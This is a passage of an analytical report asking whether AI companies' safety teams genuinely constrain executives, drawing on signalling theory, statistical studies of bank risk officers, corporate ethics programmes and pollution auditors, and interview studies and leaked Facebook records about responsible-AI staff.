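A promise to publish every overruled recommendation is a better signal. Suppose, again with invented figures, that each publication costs a company $5 million in lost business. Keeping the promise costs a company $10 million a year if it overrules its team twice, and $100 million if it does so 20 times. If the promise earns trust worth $50 million, only the first company gains by making it. If it earns $200 million, both companies will make it, and we would have to read what they publish to tell them apart. *Demonstrating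 Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) describes the same limit for governments that want to reassure their rivals about powerful AI: an aggressive state will make sacrifices to send a reassuring signal if it expects to gain enough later.

A company that gives up a finished product loses the sales whether or not its executives trust the safety team's judgement. But executives who trust the team also believe they have avoided an accident, so the sacrifice seems more worthwhile to them. Executives who ignore the team see only the lost revenue and whatever publicity they can get for giving up the product. This difference disappears if the product was going to fail anyway, so we need some evidence that people would have bought it.

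Patell and Guest raise two further problems that apply by analogy to companies. The sender can change after sending the signal, as when a company gets a new chief executive. The stakes can also grow. A company's decision to give up a product worth $20 million is weak evidence of what it would do with one worth $20 billion.

CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, distinguishes costly signals in AI partly by when the sender bears the cost. A company that publicly commits to testing its models loses something only if it breaks the commitment, whereas one that builds a testing facility spends money at the start. Investing in models whose workings are easier to understand also costs money early, but the company may recover it. Continuing verification costs something every year. Yearly costs are the most useful for judging a safety team because we can see whether the company keeps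 paying them after its leaders or prospects change.

A signal can stop being informative once everyone sends it. Spence described a market in which everyone buys the same education because employers assume the worst of anyone without it, so employers learn nothing from it. Safety frameworks may work like this among the largest developers, where having one is normal. Spence's employers can correct their beliefs once they see how productive their hires are, but customers get hardly any such feedback about whether a safety team has prevented disasters, so they could keep trusting a worthless sign for years.

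### How signs reach outsiders

Companies keep most of their decisions secret, so we won't hear of every resignation and every abandoned product, although the worked example assumed we would. They don't always do this to hide something embarrassing. A full account of why testers objected to a model might help someone build a weapon, and CSET notes that disclosing information as a signal conflicts with privacy and security.

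Secrecy mainly weakens the evidence from not hearing of any abandoned product. TASO's *Process tracing briefing* borrows the example of feeling for change in a pocket, where finding none is strong evidence that there is none. A company's product decisions are much harder to search. If outsiders hear of only one in five abandoned products, whichever kind of company abandoned them, a known case still has a ratio of 6, but the ratio for hearing of no case rises from 0.74 to 0.95, which is almost no evidence.

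The evidence is even weaker if the two kinds of company differ in what they announce. Suppose the company with a decorative team publicises every sacrifice, while the company whose team is a real check treats such decisions as routine and mentions one in five. We would then hear of a sacrifice with probability 0.05 from the first and 0.06 from the second, and the ratio would drop from 6 to 1.2.

Scoring systems that rely on public information have this problem too. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) turned companies' promises into observable indicators. One indicator covers bug bounties, which are rewards for reporting flaws in a product, and its criteria include giving the public enough information to gauge what the scheme does. That rule is sensible for an outsider, but a company can fail it either by having no scheme or by running one privately.

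A company can also choose which true things to publish. Imagine two companies whose safety teams each make 20 costly recommendations. One team changes its company's plans 16 times and the other twice. If an auditor picks a recommendation at random and finds that it changed the plan, the likelihood ratio in favor of the first team is 0.8 / 0.1, or 8. If the company picks the case, the ratio is about 1, because both companies have at least one success. Rosenstock (2023), in *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics*, explains why such selections mislead people. In ordinary conversation we assume that a speaker gives us a fair selection of what matters, so a company that emphasizes one good result can imply that the rest were similar without stating anything false.

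Leaks have the opposite bias, because an employee whose advice the company took has little reason to risk a job by talking to a journalist, whereas someone who lost an important argument may feel obliged to. In the example above, the influential team lost 4 arguments and the other lost 18, so an angry former employee of either company could give an accurate account of being overruled. A single leaked defeat is therefore weak evidence about a team's influence, though a leaked record of all 20 recommendations would nearly settle the matter.

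People can stage a sign if they know that others are watching it. Rosenstock connects this to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. If legislators rewarded postponed launches, a company could set each announced launch date a month early and then postpone it. If they rewarded large safety teams, it could count its spam-filter engineers as safety staff. Rosenstock observes that small deceptions survive more easily with vague units such as bushels than with precise ones such as kilograms, and "safety researcher" is closer to the vague kind. Old evidence is therefore somewhat more valuable, because a company can't now change how it behaved before anyone thought of counting its delays, though it can still choose which parts of that history to release.

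A safety team's influence is hardest to see when the company accepts its advice early, because nobody then writes a recommendation that an executive could overrule. A very effective team might therefore leave little record of its influence.

Weingast and Moran got around the equivalent problem in Congress by checking whether an agency's behaviour followed changes in its overseers. They compared the Federal Trade Commission's choice of cases between 1964 and 1976 with a lobby group's ratings of how liberal the members of its Senate oversight subcommittee were. When the subcommittee was more liberal, the commission brought a larger share of its cases under a consumer lending law. They took this as evidence of regular control that public hearings did not reveal.

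The same comparison could work for an AI company. If product plans become more cautious soon after a stricter person takes over the safety team, and before that person formally objects to anything, the team probably has influence. It probably doesn't if plans look the same under strict and lenient heads. This inference can fail when executives appoint a strict head because they have already decided to be more careful, so the comparison is more reliable if the previous head left for unrelated reasons.

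### Candidate signs

Some of the signs below are visible to the public, while others would require a regulator or an outside reviewer to see internal records.

| Sign | If the team is a real check | If the team is only a reputational asset | What could mislead us |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Overruled advice with reasons recorded** | The record includes expensive requests. Executives granted many of them and answered the rest with specific reasons before launch. | The record is empty, contains only cheap requests, or gives reasons that someone wrote afterwards. | Advice that changed a plan early never enters the record. |
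| **Published dissent** | Current staff criticise particular decisions under their own names, and the company answers the criticism. | Dissent comes mostly from leaks and former staff, who describe the same unanswered objections. | Satisfied staff have little reason to speak up, and confidentiality rules may silence the others. |
| **Resource trends** | Staff and computing power keep pace with the models' dangers, even when the public loses interest. | Resources rise after bad publicity and shrink once it passes. | The company can relabel ordinary product work as safety. |
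| **Costly delays** | The company holds back a product that would have sold, and names the finding that stopped it. | Delays are brief, or happen when the product wasn't ready anyway. | Lawyers or engineers may have caused the delay. |
| **Treatment of objectors** | People who opposed a launch keep their access and still take part in later decisions. | They lose projects or jobs, and colleagues who approved the launch replace them. | Companies seldom explain personnel decisions, and an objector may also have done poor work. |
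| **Outside access** | Reviewers choose which records to examine and can publish without the company's approval. | The company chooses the records and can hold back the findings. | Security can justify some limits, and a reviewer may depend on the company for future work. |

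## Statistical studies of compliance, risk and ethics functions in other industries

Nobody has collected these signs for enough AI companies to analyse them statistically, and there are so few leading developers that the dataset would be tiny even if they all opened their records. Other industries offer larger samples, and researchers have studied their corporate ethics programmes, bank risk managers, diversity staff, pollution auditors and the financial plans that boards adopt to reassure shareholders. These researchers could often compare what a company had set up with what it then did.

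### Plans that companies announced and didn't carry out

Some of the best measurements of decoupling concern share buybacks. The board authorises the company to buy its own shares, and the purchases return to shareholders cash that managers might otherwise spend on perks or unwise acquisitions. The programme states how many shares the company may buy but not when, so managers can get credit for announcing one without buying any shares.

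Westphal and Zajac (2001), in *Decoupling Policy from Practice*, followed 412 American companies from 1985 to 1991, when investors were pressing managers to show that they served shareholders. In each year that a share buyback plan was open, companies bought an average of 9% of the shares the plan allowed. Across plans from the previous ten years, companies had left an average of 57% of the shares unbought.

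They then asked which companies failed to follow through, and scored each chief executive's power over the board. The score was higher if the chief executive had served a long time relative to the directors, if many directors had joined later, if the chief executive also chaired the board, and if the directors owned little stock. Companies with powerful chief executives bought back fewer shares. Companies also bought back fewer shares if they shared directors with others that had left their plans unused. This suggests that boards learn from one another that an unused plan does no harm.

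The effect of power was small. Companies whose chief executive was one standard deviation more powerful than average bought back about 0.4 percentage points less a year, against an average of 9%. Companies can also have good reasons to drop a buyback, such as a lawsuit or a price war, although Westphal and Zajac doubt that these events coincide with powerful chief executives often enough to explain the result. The pattern is still relevant to OpenAI, where the chief executive or a delegate appoints the advisory group that reviews the company's launches.

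Kellogg Insight's *(When and How) Do Markets Learn?* (2008) describes a later study by the same two researchers, covering 860 buyback plans at 463 companies between 1980 and 1994. The share-price reaction to new plans turned from negative to positive in the mid-1980s and kept improving while companies carried out fewer of their plans. This is good evidence for the critics' premise that people trust a structure whether or not it has any effect, because these investors had money at stake and could have checked. But investors may also infer from an announcement that managers think the shares are cheap. That information can be true and useful even if the company never buys any shares, in which case the investors were not fooled.

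*Substance and Symbolism in CEOs' Long-Term Incentive Plans* (Westphal and Zajac, 1994) found a similar gap between adopting and using long-term incentive plans, which are supposed to tie a chief executive's pay to the company's performance. Companies granted no shares under 54% of the plans. Unused plans were especially common where the chief executive was powerful or the company had performed poorly. Early adopters were more likely to intend to use their plans, while later ones may have adopted them for legitimacy. If AI safety frameworks follow the same pattern, the companies that adopted them later deserve more suspicion than those that introduced them.

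In *Symbolic Management of Stockholders*, Westphal and Zajac (1998) used ten years of data from more than 400 corporations to study how symbolic incentive plans affect other reforms. They found that merely symbolic actions could please shareholders and also deter changes that would have reduced the chief executive's control over the board. This finding comes closest to statistical support for Remmelt's fear that looking safe weakens the pressure for restrictions. However, 54% should not be used as the starting probability that an AI safety team is merely symbolic, because an incentive plan costs nothing to leave unused, whereas a safety team draws salaries and produces work that somebody has to ignore.

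Ethics programmes are more like safety teams in this respect, because they have staff and duties. In *Integrated and decoupled corporate social performance* (1999), Gary Weaver, Linda Treviño and Philip Cochran used survey answers and archival data to study why some programmes are easier than others to separate from daily work. A code of conduct that employees sign once a year would be easy to separate, while making ethical behaviour part of each manager's appraisal is harder because it affects promotions. They found that external pressure tended to produce easily separated programmes, while commitment from top managers could produce both kinds.

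The companion study *Corporate ethics programs as control systems* (1999) found that a company's environment had more influence on how much its ethics programme covered, while management's commitment had more influence on how the programme tried to control behaviour. In *Corporate Ethics Practices in the Mid-1990s*, the same three researchers, Weaver, Treviño and Cochran, surveyed the Fortune 1000, a list of the largest American companies, and judged that the vast majority had chosen the cheaper and possibly more symbolic activities.

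These studies rely partly on companies' own descriptions, and a manager who cares about ethics may describe the programme too favourably. They are also weak evidence about causes, since a scandal might lead a company to develop both committed managers and a serious programme. But if the pattern is right, a law that requires AI companies to have a safety framework will reliably produce frameworks, while whether a framework affects a launch will depend much more on the executives than on the law.

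### Bank risk managers and the financial crisis

Bank risk managers have a job much closer to that of an AI safety team. Traders and executives can earn large bonuses from gambles that pay off in most years but occasionally ruin the bank, and the risk manager is supposed to stop those gambles. *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (Ellul and Yerramilli, 2012) tested whether banks with stronger risk managers suffered less in the financial crisis. The main rival hypothesis was that banks appoint risk managers to satisfy supervisors and leave the real power with the trading desks.

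They studied 72 listed American bank holding companies (the parent companies of banks), which together held 78% of the banking system's assets at the end of 2007. From annual reports and regulatory filings, they built an index of six items about the chief risk officer (the executive in charge of risk across the whole bank) and the board committee that oversees risk. They combined the items using principal component analysis, which weights them to capture as much of the variation between banks as possible. The right-hand column of the table is an analogy with AI companies and was not part of the study.

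| Item in the index | How common it was across all banks and years | Possible equivalent at an AI company |
|---|---|---|
| The bank has a chief risk officer | 81% | One person answers for the safety of all models |
| The chief risk officer is an executive officer | 40% | The head of safety is a senior executive |
| The chief risk officer is among the five best-paid executives | 21% | The head of safety is among the five best-paid executives |
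| The chief risk officer's pay, without stock and options, as a share of the chief executive's | 31% on average, partly estimated | The same ratio for the head of safety |
| An independent director on the risk committee has worked in finance | 31% | A director on the board's safety committee has worked in AI safety |
| The risk committee meets more often than the average bank's | 44% | The safety committee meets more often than its counterparts elsewhere |

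Ellul and Yerramilli measured tail risk, which is the average loss on a bank's shares over the worst 5% of trading days in a year. This loss averaged 4.7%. Banks with a higher index in 2005 and 2006 had lower tail risk, fewer bad loans, higher profits and better share returns in 2007 and 2008. From 1995 to 2010, a higher index in one year also went with lower tail risk in the next, once the researchers adjusted for size, funding and other differences between banks. Without those adjustments, the correlation was not statistically significant.

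The index records rank, pay and expertise, but not whether a trader ever gave up a deal because the risk officer objected. A cautious bank might take few risks and also pay its risk officer well, without either one causing the other. Ellul and Yerramilli found some evidence for this explanation. Banks with the highest tail risk during the Russian crisis of 1998 had weaker risk management over the following decade and did not strengthen it any more than other banks did, which suggests a lasting appetite for risk. The researchers therefore also compared each bank with itself over time and ran further tests for changes in its appetite for risk. They concluded that such changes could not explain the whole result, but admitted that it is very difficult to separate the effect of risk management from that of risk appetite.

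Kim Pernell, Jiwook Jung and Dobbin (2017) come close to the opposite conclusion in *The Hazards of Expert Control*. They found that many banks' holdings of new, complex and untested derivatives soared after they appointed chief risk officers. They suggest that the risk officers came in seeking the highest return for a given level of risk, which made the derivatives attractive. They also point to moral licensing, the tendency of people who have done something responsible to feel free to take more chances afterwards.

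The Dodd-Frank Act, the main American banking law to follow the crisis, made a more direct test possible. The law and the rules under it required banks with at least $10 billion in assets to have a risk committee on the board, and banks with at least $50 billion to have a chief risk officer too. *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk* (Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues, 2019) examined 94 banks from 2005 to 2015. It compared banks that had to add a risk committee or chief risk officer with banks above the same threshold that already had one. If the additions reduced risk, it should have fallen further at the banks that had to make them.

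Risk fell at both sets of banks after the law passed, and adding a risk committee made no detectable difference. A new chief risk officer was associated with an increase in share-price volatility equal to 23% of the median bank's volatility. A second comparison, between banks just above and just below the $10 billion threshold, also showed no effect from risk committees.

Only 14 banks had to create a risk committee and only four had to appoint a chief risk officer, so the apparent increase in risk could easily be due to one or two unusual banks. The banks that already had these positions are also an imperfect comparison, because they became riskier during the crisis than the others did.

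The studies also measured different things. Ellul and Yerramilli counted chief credit and compliance officers with bank-wide duties as risk officers, so by 2008 every bank in their sample had one. After that, differences in their index came from pay, rank and the quality of the board's committee. Balasubramanyan and colleagues looked only at whether a bank had the position. Creating the position may do nothing while giving its holder high rank does a great deal. In another study they cite, banks whose chief risk officer reported to the board had better share returns in 2007 and 2008, while having a risk committee made no difference. A less encouraging possibility is that strong risk management results from a bank's existing caution, and that a law can require it without making a bank cautious.

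Later studies have not settled whether these functions change how firms behave. Baugh, Ege and Yust found in *Internal control quality and bank risk-taking and performance* that banks which disclosed a serious weakness in their internal controls between 2005 and 2017 went on to take more risk and perform worse. *Risk governance*, a study from Cranfield University, reports that how boards decide how much risk to accept is strongly associated with performance and tail risk. Both results suggest that the functions have a real effect, but, as in the earlier work, a firm's character could explain both its controls and its results.

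Stulz, Tompkins and colleagues (2021), in *Why do bank boards have risk committees?*, question whether a risk committee should be judged by whether it lowers risk. Many large, complex banks set up risk committees before the law required them, and a new committee did not reduce a bank's risk on average. In their theory, a committee can be valuable without making the bank less risky, because a board that trusts its information about risk may reasonably decide to take more of it.

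### Who answers for the result

In *Best Practices or Best Guesses?*, Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly (2006) compared several ways of increasing diversity in management. They asked 708 private American workplaces which diversity measures they had used and when, and matched the answers with employers' workforce reports to the federal government. The data covered 1971 to 2002, so the researchers could see whether the shares of white women, black women and black men in management rose after a workplace adopted each measure.

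Diversity training and evaluations of managers' diversity efforts had the least effect, while mentoring and networking had modest effects. The broadest gains followed when an employer made someone responsible for results by appointing diversity staff, setting up a committee or adopting a plan with goals. The other four measures also worked better in workplaces that had assigned responsibility.

An employer that appoints diversity staff may already have decided to change, and people asked about the past may misremember when a programme began. The comparison between measures is still informative, because an employer that only wanted to look good could have chosen any of them. It suggests checking whether an AI company makes a named person answer for the result, and not only whether it has safety training and internal scorecards. That person also needs a measurable result to answer for, and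 an AI company has no count of catastrophes avoided comparable to the employers' yearly count of their managers.

*Chief sustainability officers and corporate social (ir)responsibility* (Fu, Tang and Chen, 2020) compared large American companies with and without a chief sustainability officer among their top executives, using outside ratings of good and harmful conduct. Companies with such an officer did more good and less harm, and the difference was larger for harm. This is encouraging for safety teams, whose task is also to prevent harm. However, sustainability officers may improve ratings partly by giving raters better information, and a company may create the position because it has already decided to improve its conduct.

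### Whether anyone checks the conduct

The ethics studies suggest that external pressure mostly produces symbolic programmes, but they do not distinguish between pressure to have a programme and pressure to behave well. *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (Short and Toffel, 2010) studies pressure to behave well. It uses data from 1993 to 2003 on American industrial facilities covered by the Clean Air Act. Some had promised the environmental regulator that they would police themselves, and the paper examines which of these went on to comply better with the law.

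Facilities were more likely to keep their promise to regulate themselves if regulators closely monitored them and their competitors. They were less likely to keep it if they had made it under an explicit threat of punishment or had a history of poor compliance. Short and Toffel concluded that self-regulation can add to ordinary enforcement but can't replace it. Regulators did not choose at random which facilities to monitor, so monitoring may not explain the whole difference. The result for facilities with poor compliance records suggests that asking a reckless company for a safety framework may not reform it.

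The strongest evidence comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, because researchers there randomly assigned who worked under which rules. Gujarat required many industrial plants to have a private auditor measure their pollution each year and report to the state regulator. Each plant chose and paid its auditor and could hire a different one next time, so an auditor who reported a violation might lose a client.

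*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment run with the regulator at 473 plants in two industrial regions. The researchers placed about half of the plants under a new system for two years. They assigned auditors to these plants at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent engineers repeated a random sample of the auditors' measurements, and in the second year auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

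Under the old system, auditors' readings clustered suspiciously just below the legal limit. Auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for particulates (the fine dust in smoke), while independent measurements showed that 59% did. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to pass a plant falsely. In response, plants under the new system cut their pollution by about a fifth of a standard deviation compared with plants under the old one. The dirtiest plants, which were most at risk of action by the regulator, made the largest cuts.

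Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new one. Their skill and character can't have changed from one plant to the next, so the difference came from who chose them, who paid them and who checked their work. The Gujarat results suggest one way that capable, sincere people could end up providing cover, which critics of AI safety teams often have to explain. An in-house safety team is in much the same position as auditors under the old system, since the company whose products it judges hires it, pays it and can reorganise it.

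The experiment changed several things at once, so we can't tell how much each one contributed. Another study of Gujarat's plants, *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), found that simply inspecting plants much more often did little to reduce average pollution. Officials already focused on the plants they suspected of the worst violations, and many of the extra visits went to plants with less serious violations.

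The researchers also noticed that a few auditors under the old system did good work. *What Does Reputation Buy?* (2013) suggests that these auditors stayed in business because their good name protected selected clients from the regulator. Their clients received fewer costly penalties, and the auditors seemed to earn more, though that estimate was imprecise. An honest expert can therefore help protect a client from penalties even in a market where most of the reports are false.

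### How far the findings apply to AI companies

Each of these studies relied on outcomes that were frequent or easy to measure. A year has about 250 trading days, so Ellul and Yerramilli had a dozen bad days to examine for every bank every year. Engineers in Gujarat could measure the smoke from a chimney in an afternoon. An AI company might go for years without a catastrophe, and incidents like the break-in at Hugging Face are too few and too varied for this kind of analysis. The findings therefore apply least to the dangers for which AI companies wrote their safety frameworks and best to the harms they see daily, such as fraud and abusive accounts, where researchers could in principle run similar studies.

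Most of the studies also measured results rather than whether the function changed decisions, which is the question about a safety team. If an AI company releases a stronger model because its safeguards staff have built a good filter, the staff have changed the decision, but the total risk may still rise. The absence of any effect at the banks is therefore weaker evidence against real checks than it first appears. The favourable results are also weaker evidence for real checks, because a cautious company could have a good record and a respected safety team that has never needed to change a decision.

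Regulators are also weaker in AI. The American factories and the plants in Gujarat faced agencies that could take their own measurements and punish violations. AI law still relies largely on rules that companies write for themselves, and few officials could repeat a developer's tests. AI companies are therefore more like the firms in the ethics studies, which faced pressure to have a programme but little inspection of what it did. Better inspection might not be enough, however. Banks are among the most closely supervised companies in the world, yet their legally required risk committees had no measurable effect.

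Staff are the main reason to be more hopeful about AI companies. Gujarat's plants could easily find another auditor, but an AI company that loses an experienced alignment researcher may struggle to replace them. Many of these researchers also took up the work because they fear what AI might do, so they are less likely than the banks' risk officers to start out aiming for the best return for a given risk. None of the studies measured how much influence experts gain when they are hard to replace. Moral licensing doesn't depend on the experts' motives, though, so an executive may still feel safer taking chances because the company employs people who worry about AI.

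The small number of AI companies limits what future studies could find. The four banks that had to appoint chief risk officers were too few to support a firm conclusion, and a comparison of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind would include only three companies. Researchers could get a larger sample by studying individual model releases, since each company makes many. A regulator could, for example, assign outside evaluators to releases at random, pay them from a common fund and have a second team repeat some of the tests. If the companies' own safety staff then reported more dangers on the releases they knew outsiders would recheck, we would learn that they had been underreporting dangers on the others.

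## Interviews, fieldwork and leaked records from technology companies

The statistical studies compared what companies had set up with what happened afterwards, but they could not show how managers responded to warnings. Other researchers have interviewed the staff who give those warnings. Most of these staff worked on what companies call responsible AI or AI ethics. They dealt with models that serve some groups of users worse than others, chatbots that produce abuse, and feeds that spread false claims. The main studies rely on interviews from 2023 or earlier, so they describe the teams that came before today's frontier safety teams.

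### Why companies created the jobs

For *Owning Ethics* (2019), Metcalf, Moss and boyd did ethnographic fieldwork and interviewed 17 people, most of them responsible for ethics at technology companies with more than 1,000 employees. Nearly all of them named outside pressure as a main reason their jobs existed. The study's main finding was that people hired to bring outside criticism into the company handled it in the industry's usual ways, by looking for a checklist or software tool that would solve the problem, trusting talented engineers to judge the harm, and asking only for what the market would bear. One engineer admitted that the appearance of effort sometimes mattered more than results.

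Meyer and Rowan would have expected this, but a company's reason for creating a job doesn't determine what the person in it achieves. One interviewee spent much of her paid time criticising her own industry, and described turning the Universal Declaration of Human Rights into a practical guideline for screening out customers. If her company turned away paying customers because of that guideline, she was a real check.

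Some teams also grew out of volunteer work by employees. For *Where Responsible AI meets Reality*, Rakova, Yang and colleagues (2020) interviewed 26 practitioners from 19 organisations, mostly in late 2019. Fourteen worked alone, and 11 did the work as volunteers on top of their official jobs. The researchers found that most organisations acted only under pressure from the press or the law, and otherwise left the work to individuals. In several cases, a company created a full-time team only after volunteers had investigated possible bias in models being prepared for release. The origin of these teams doesn't fit the picture of a team that executives set up for show.

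### Persuasion in place of authority

For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Ali, Christin and colleagues interviewed 25 people, most of them current or former ethics staff at technology companies, and spent about 40 hours observing industry talks and conferences. They concluded that companies had decoupled their ethics policies from their practice, and that staff tried to close the gap through personal persuasion.

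Product teams were mostly friendly to ethics staff. But executives rarely gave ethics staff the authority to require a change, so a recommendation tended to succeed if its author knew influential people. One interviewee would find out who had the most influence on a product team and make sure that person was there when he presented his results. Another had to ask engineers for help often enough to do her job, but not so often that they resented her.

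Influence of this kind can change products, but it is uneven. Ethics staff focused on teams that welcomed them and sometimes gave up on the others, which may have needed them more. One director, interviewed for contrast, said he had never needed his company's fairness team because ethical problems rarely surfaced there, but academics had repeatedly criticised his part of the company for racial bias. The researchers also contacted ten product managers they knew at large technology firms, and only one of the six who replied had heard of a responsible-AI team at their company. A safety framework has a clear advantage here because it can require a model to go to the safety team whether or not the product manager likes the team or knows it exists.

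Reorganisations especially harm people who depend on personal contacts. One intern had three bosses in three months and couldn't find out which projects his colleagues had already tried. When OpenAI reassigned its preparedness team's subjects to staff in existing teams, the technical work may have continued unharmed, but any influence that came from one person's standing with an executive would have been harder to hand over.

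### Metrics and deadlines

Product managers answer for revenue, user numbers and launch dates, which their companies measure constantly. Ethics staff usually have prevented harms to show for their work, and these are hard to count. The same intern had to show that his company would lose more money by leaving harmful content alone than by slowing its spread, but he never saw evidence that strong while he was there. The company assumed the product was acceptable until a critic proved otherwise, and its data systems were poorly suited to producing that proof.

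Even engineers who wanted to help asked whether their model had to score 80% or 85%, and often neither the law nor research specified a score. Frontier developers have partly solved this problem. OpenAI sets test scores in advance, so its testers can cite them in meetings instead of only raising a concern. Someone still has to choose those scores, and the argument may shift to that choice.

*Minimum Viable Ethics* (Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer, 2024) offers the closest look at whether this work changes products. It draws on interviews with 26 ethics professionals at eight companies, conducted between February and July 2023. The study found that staff had become good at building reviews and tools but had little say over what product teams did with the findings. An applied scientist who joined a high-priority project three months before launch summarised the instructions as "It doesn't matter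 what you find or what you think. Do your best." That company had well-defined ethics guidelines and release procedures, so its documents would have given an outsider a very different impression.

Product teams often thought about ethics only at the end of development, when there was no time to collect better training data, so they used quick patches. One company introduced a list of forbidden words before some public demonstrations, and the list broke other systems. Product teams sometimes kept release dates secret from the ethics staff. One team of testers couldn't access the system in the form customers would use, and had to write their own programs to collect its output.

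Interviewees had far more control over measuring problems than over fixing them, because measuring doesn't delay anything. Published test results are therefore weaker evidence of influence than changes to the product. Many interviewees had little idea how product teams weighed their advice, and several thought product managers should make the decision. Interviewees could reliably report attending meetings, but were less able to judge what the company would have done without them.

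### Help from lawyers, newspapers and crises

Staff who lacked authority invoked other sources of it, most effectively the law. One of Ahlawat's interviewees said that a single lawyer who called something a legal requirement could override any amount of disagreement among executives. Raising concerns about the company's reputation also helped. Some practitioners who spoke to Rakova and colleagues would ask in meetings what might happen if ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, found out about a problem.

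During crises such as an election or public unrest, ethics teams had unusual freedom to change a model. That freedom soon faded, but some of the changes lasted. One engineer's emergency method for sorting sensitive content grew into a broader project. In calmer periods, some staff avoided moral language. An interviewee in the study by Ali and colleagues rarely mentioned fairness or ethics, and instead offered to help engineers make a better product.

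It is hard to say how much of this counts as a real check, because the lawyers might have acted without the ethics team. If the team found the problem and the lawyers supplied the authority, the change needed both. The interviews suggest a mixture of the two cases, since many staff took their priorities from legal colleagues.

Relying on borrowed authority also limited what the teams could achieve. A product manager who worked on fairness said there was "virtually no way" to get work done if it had no legal benefit in the near future and would significantly hurt the product. Eight of the 26 interviewees described such a limit. Ahlawat and colleagues call the result minimum viable ethics, after the minimum viable product, the simplest version of a product a company can release. Their interviews support the critics' prediction that executives usually reject expensive advice when no outsider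 would learn of the refusal. They also suggest that the new laws on frontier AI could strengthen safety staff if the laws require particular results and the company's lawyers believe someone will enforce them.

### The personal cost of objecting

Companies judged employees by product metrics, so holding up a launch could damage an employee's career. One man who had started the AI ethics work at his previous company told Ali's team that he left because he expected to be the one who found a serious problem just before or after a launch, without the seniority or legal protection to deal with it. Interviewees thought that people from marginalised groups faced greater risks, and many mentioned the researcher Timnit Gebru's departure from Google as a warning.

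*It's about power* (Widder, Zhen and colleagues, 2023) draws on 115 survey responses and 21 follow-up interviews in which software engineers described ethical concerns they had had at work. Engineers could often see a problem but lacked the power to resolve it. Workplace culture, company incentives, and worries about money or immigration status held some of them back.

What happened to a concern depended in large part on how far it called the business into question. When an engineer reported a fault in safety simulations for construction cranes, a large investigation followed and traced it to a data-entry error. An engineer at a payday lender thought it pointless to object to the lending, because he would in effect have been asking the founders to close the company. Regret about such work seems to be common. *What to do when faced with a moral dilemma as a developer* (IT Brew, 2026) describes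 a 2024 survey in which more than half of 421 developers said they had regretted the social impact of a project at their current employer.

An AI safety researcher is in a better position than these engineers, because finding problems is part of the job. The difference between the crane and the payday lender probably still matters. A company can add a filter on a researcher's advice without questioning its plans, but advice not to train the next model challenges its whole strategy.

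### Where ethics staff succeeded

The clearest successes in the same studies came from compulsory reviews. At the companies with the most developed procedures in Ahlawat's study, named people had to approve a product at several stages. Senior leaders read the documents closely enough to question whether a team had picked favourable data, and reviewers could require essential changes before release. A few of Ali's interviewees described compulsory assessments at the start of development, which sent sensitive products to a committee for approval. These interviewees usually liked the system, but most of the others had nothing like it.

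In one dispute over a generative AI product, the ethics team wanted to restrict certain sensitive inputs and outputs because people might misuse them, while the product team saw the ability to handle them as a selling point. The product team kept that ability but accepted the ethics team's stricter recommendations for other parts of the system. The ethics team was a real check on those parts, since the product team would probably not have added the limits unprompted.

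Other teams built fairness measurements into the software that engineers already used to compare versions of a product, so engineers saw the results without asking for them. But one interviewee remarked that including a metric is easier than getting anyone to act on it.

Interviews may miss some of the best results. Metcalf and colleagues noted that companies rarely talk about products they decided not to launch, so even people in the industry learn mostly from public failures. Practice has also changed since these interviews. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies published up to August 2025 and found that practitioners had become more aware of the problems and that the work had become more professional and routine, but that training was still limited and support from companies uneven. Five of the review's nine authors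 work at Microsoft Research, which makes its findings about poor training and support somewhat more persuasive than its findings about progress.

### The Facebook documents

Interviewees can forget, exaggerate or misread other people's motives. Written records from the time of a decision avoid some of these problems. In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager who had worked on civic integrity, disclosed thousands of pages of such records, in which employees discussed proposals to reduce harm on the platform.

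Keach Hagey and Jeff Horwitz of the Wall Street Journal traced one such proposal in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place. It Got Angrier Instead* (2021). Since 2018 Facebook had favoured posts that it expected to attract comments and shares, under a measure it called meaningful social interactions. Facebook's researchers found that this rewarded outrage. Staff proposed removing a boost for posts likely to be reshared in long chains. Early tests on posts about health and civic life reduced the spread of false content, and Facebook adopted the change for those subjects in the spring of 2020. When staff proposed extending it, the chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, was open to testing, but according to an employee's summary of the meeting, the company would not launch the change if it materially reduced the interactions measure.

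Outsiders lack records like this for AI safety teams. This one contains the proposal, the evidence for it, the narrower version the company accepted and the condition that blocked the rest. The staff were a real check on health and civic posts, but the chief executive overruled them, at least provisionally, on most others. A yes-or-no count of accepted recommendations would not have shown this difference.

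Facebook eventually acted on a staff warning about its ranking system, which from 2017 had treated an emoji reaction, including the angry face, as worth five likes. In *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (2021), Jeremy Merrill and Will Oremus of the Washington Post reported that an employee had warned early on that this might favour abusive posts and clickbait. Company data scientists later confirmed that posts drawing angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation. Facebook lowered the weight in stages and set it to zero for the angry face in September 2020. Users then saw less misinformation and were as active as before. Following the advice therefore did little harm to the business, but the company took about three years to do so.

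Facebook rejected the reporters' conclusions. Nick Clegg, then its vice-president for global affairs, denied that the company systematically ignored inconvenient research. Zuckerberg asked why a company that wanted to ignore research would pay for a leading research programme. That argument is weak, because a company could also pay for research to earn trust. His better argument was that the 2018 change showed people fewer viral videos even though Facebook expected them to spend less time on the site as a result. He also argued that advertisers do not want to appear beside angry content, so the company had no financial reason to promote it.

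Haugen and the reporters chose which cases to publish, and, as with most leaks, their selection probably overrepresents cases where safety advice was overruled. The cases are good evidence that executives sometimes put a product metric ahead of safety advice, but a poor guide to how often this happens. Haugen also thought that neglecting safety hurt the company. In a remark quoted by Sarder and Fiesler (2022), she described a cycle in which Facebook struggled to hire and so understaffed its projects, which led to scandals that made hiring harder still. If she was right, ignoring harm does make it harder for a company to recruit, but the effect is too slow to save a particular safety proposal.

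### How far the findings apply to frontier developers

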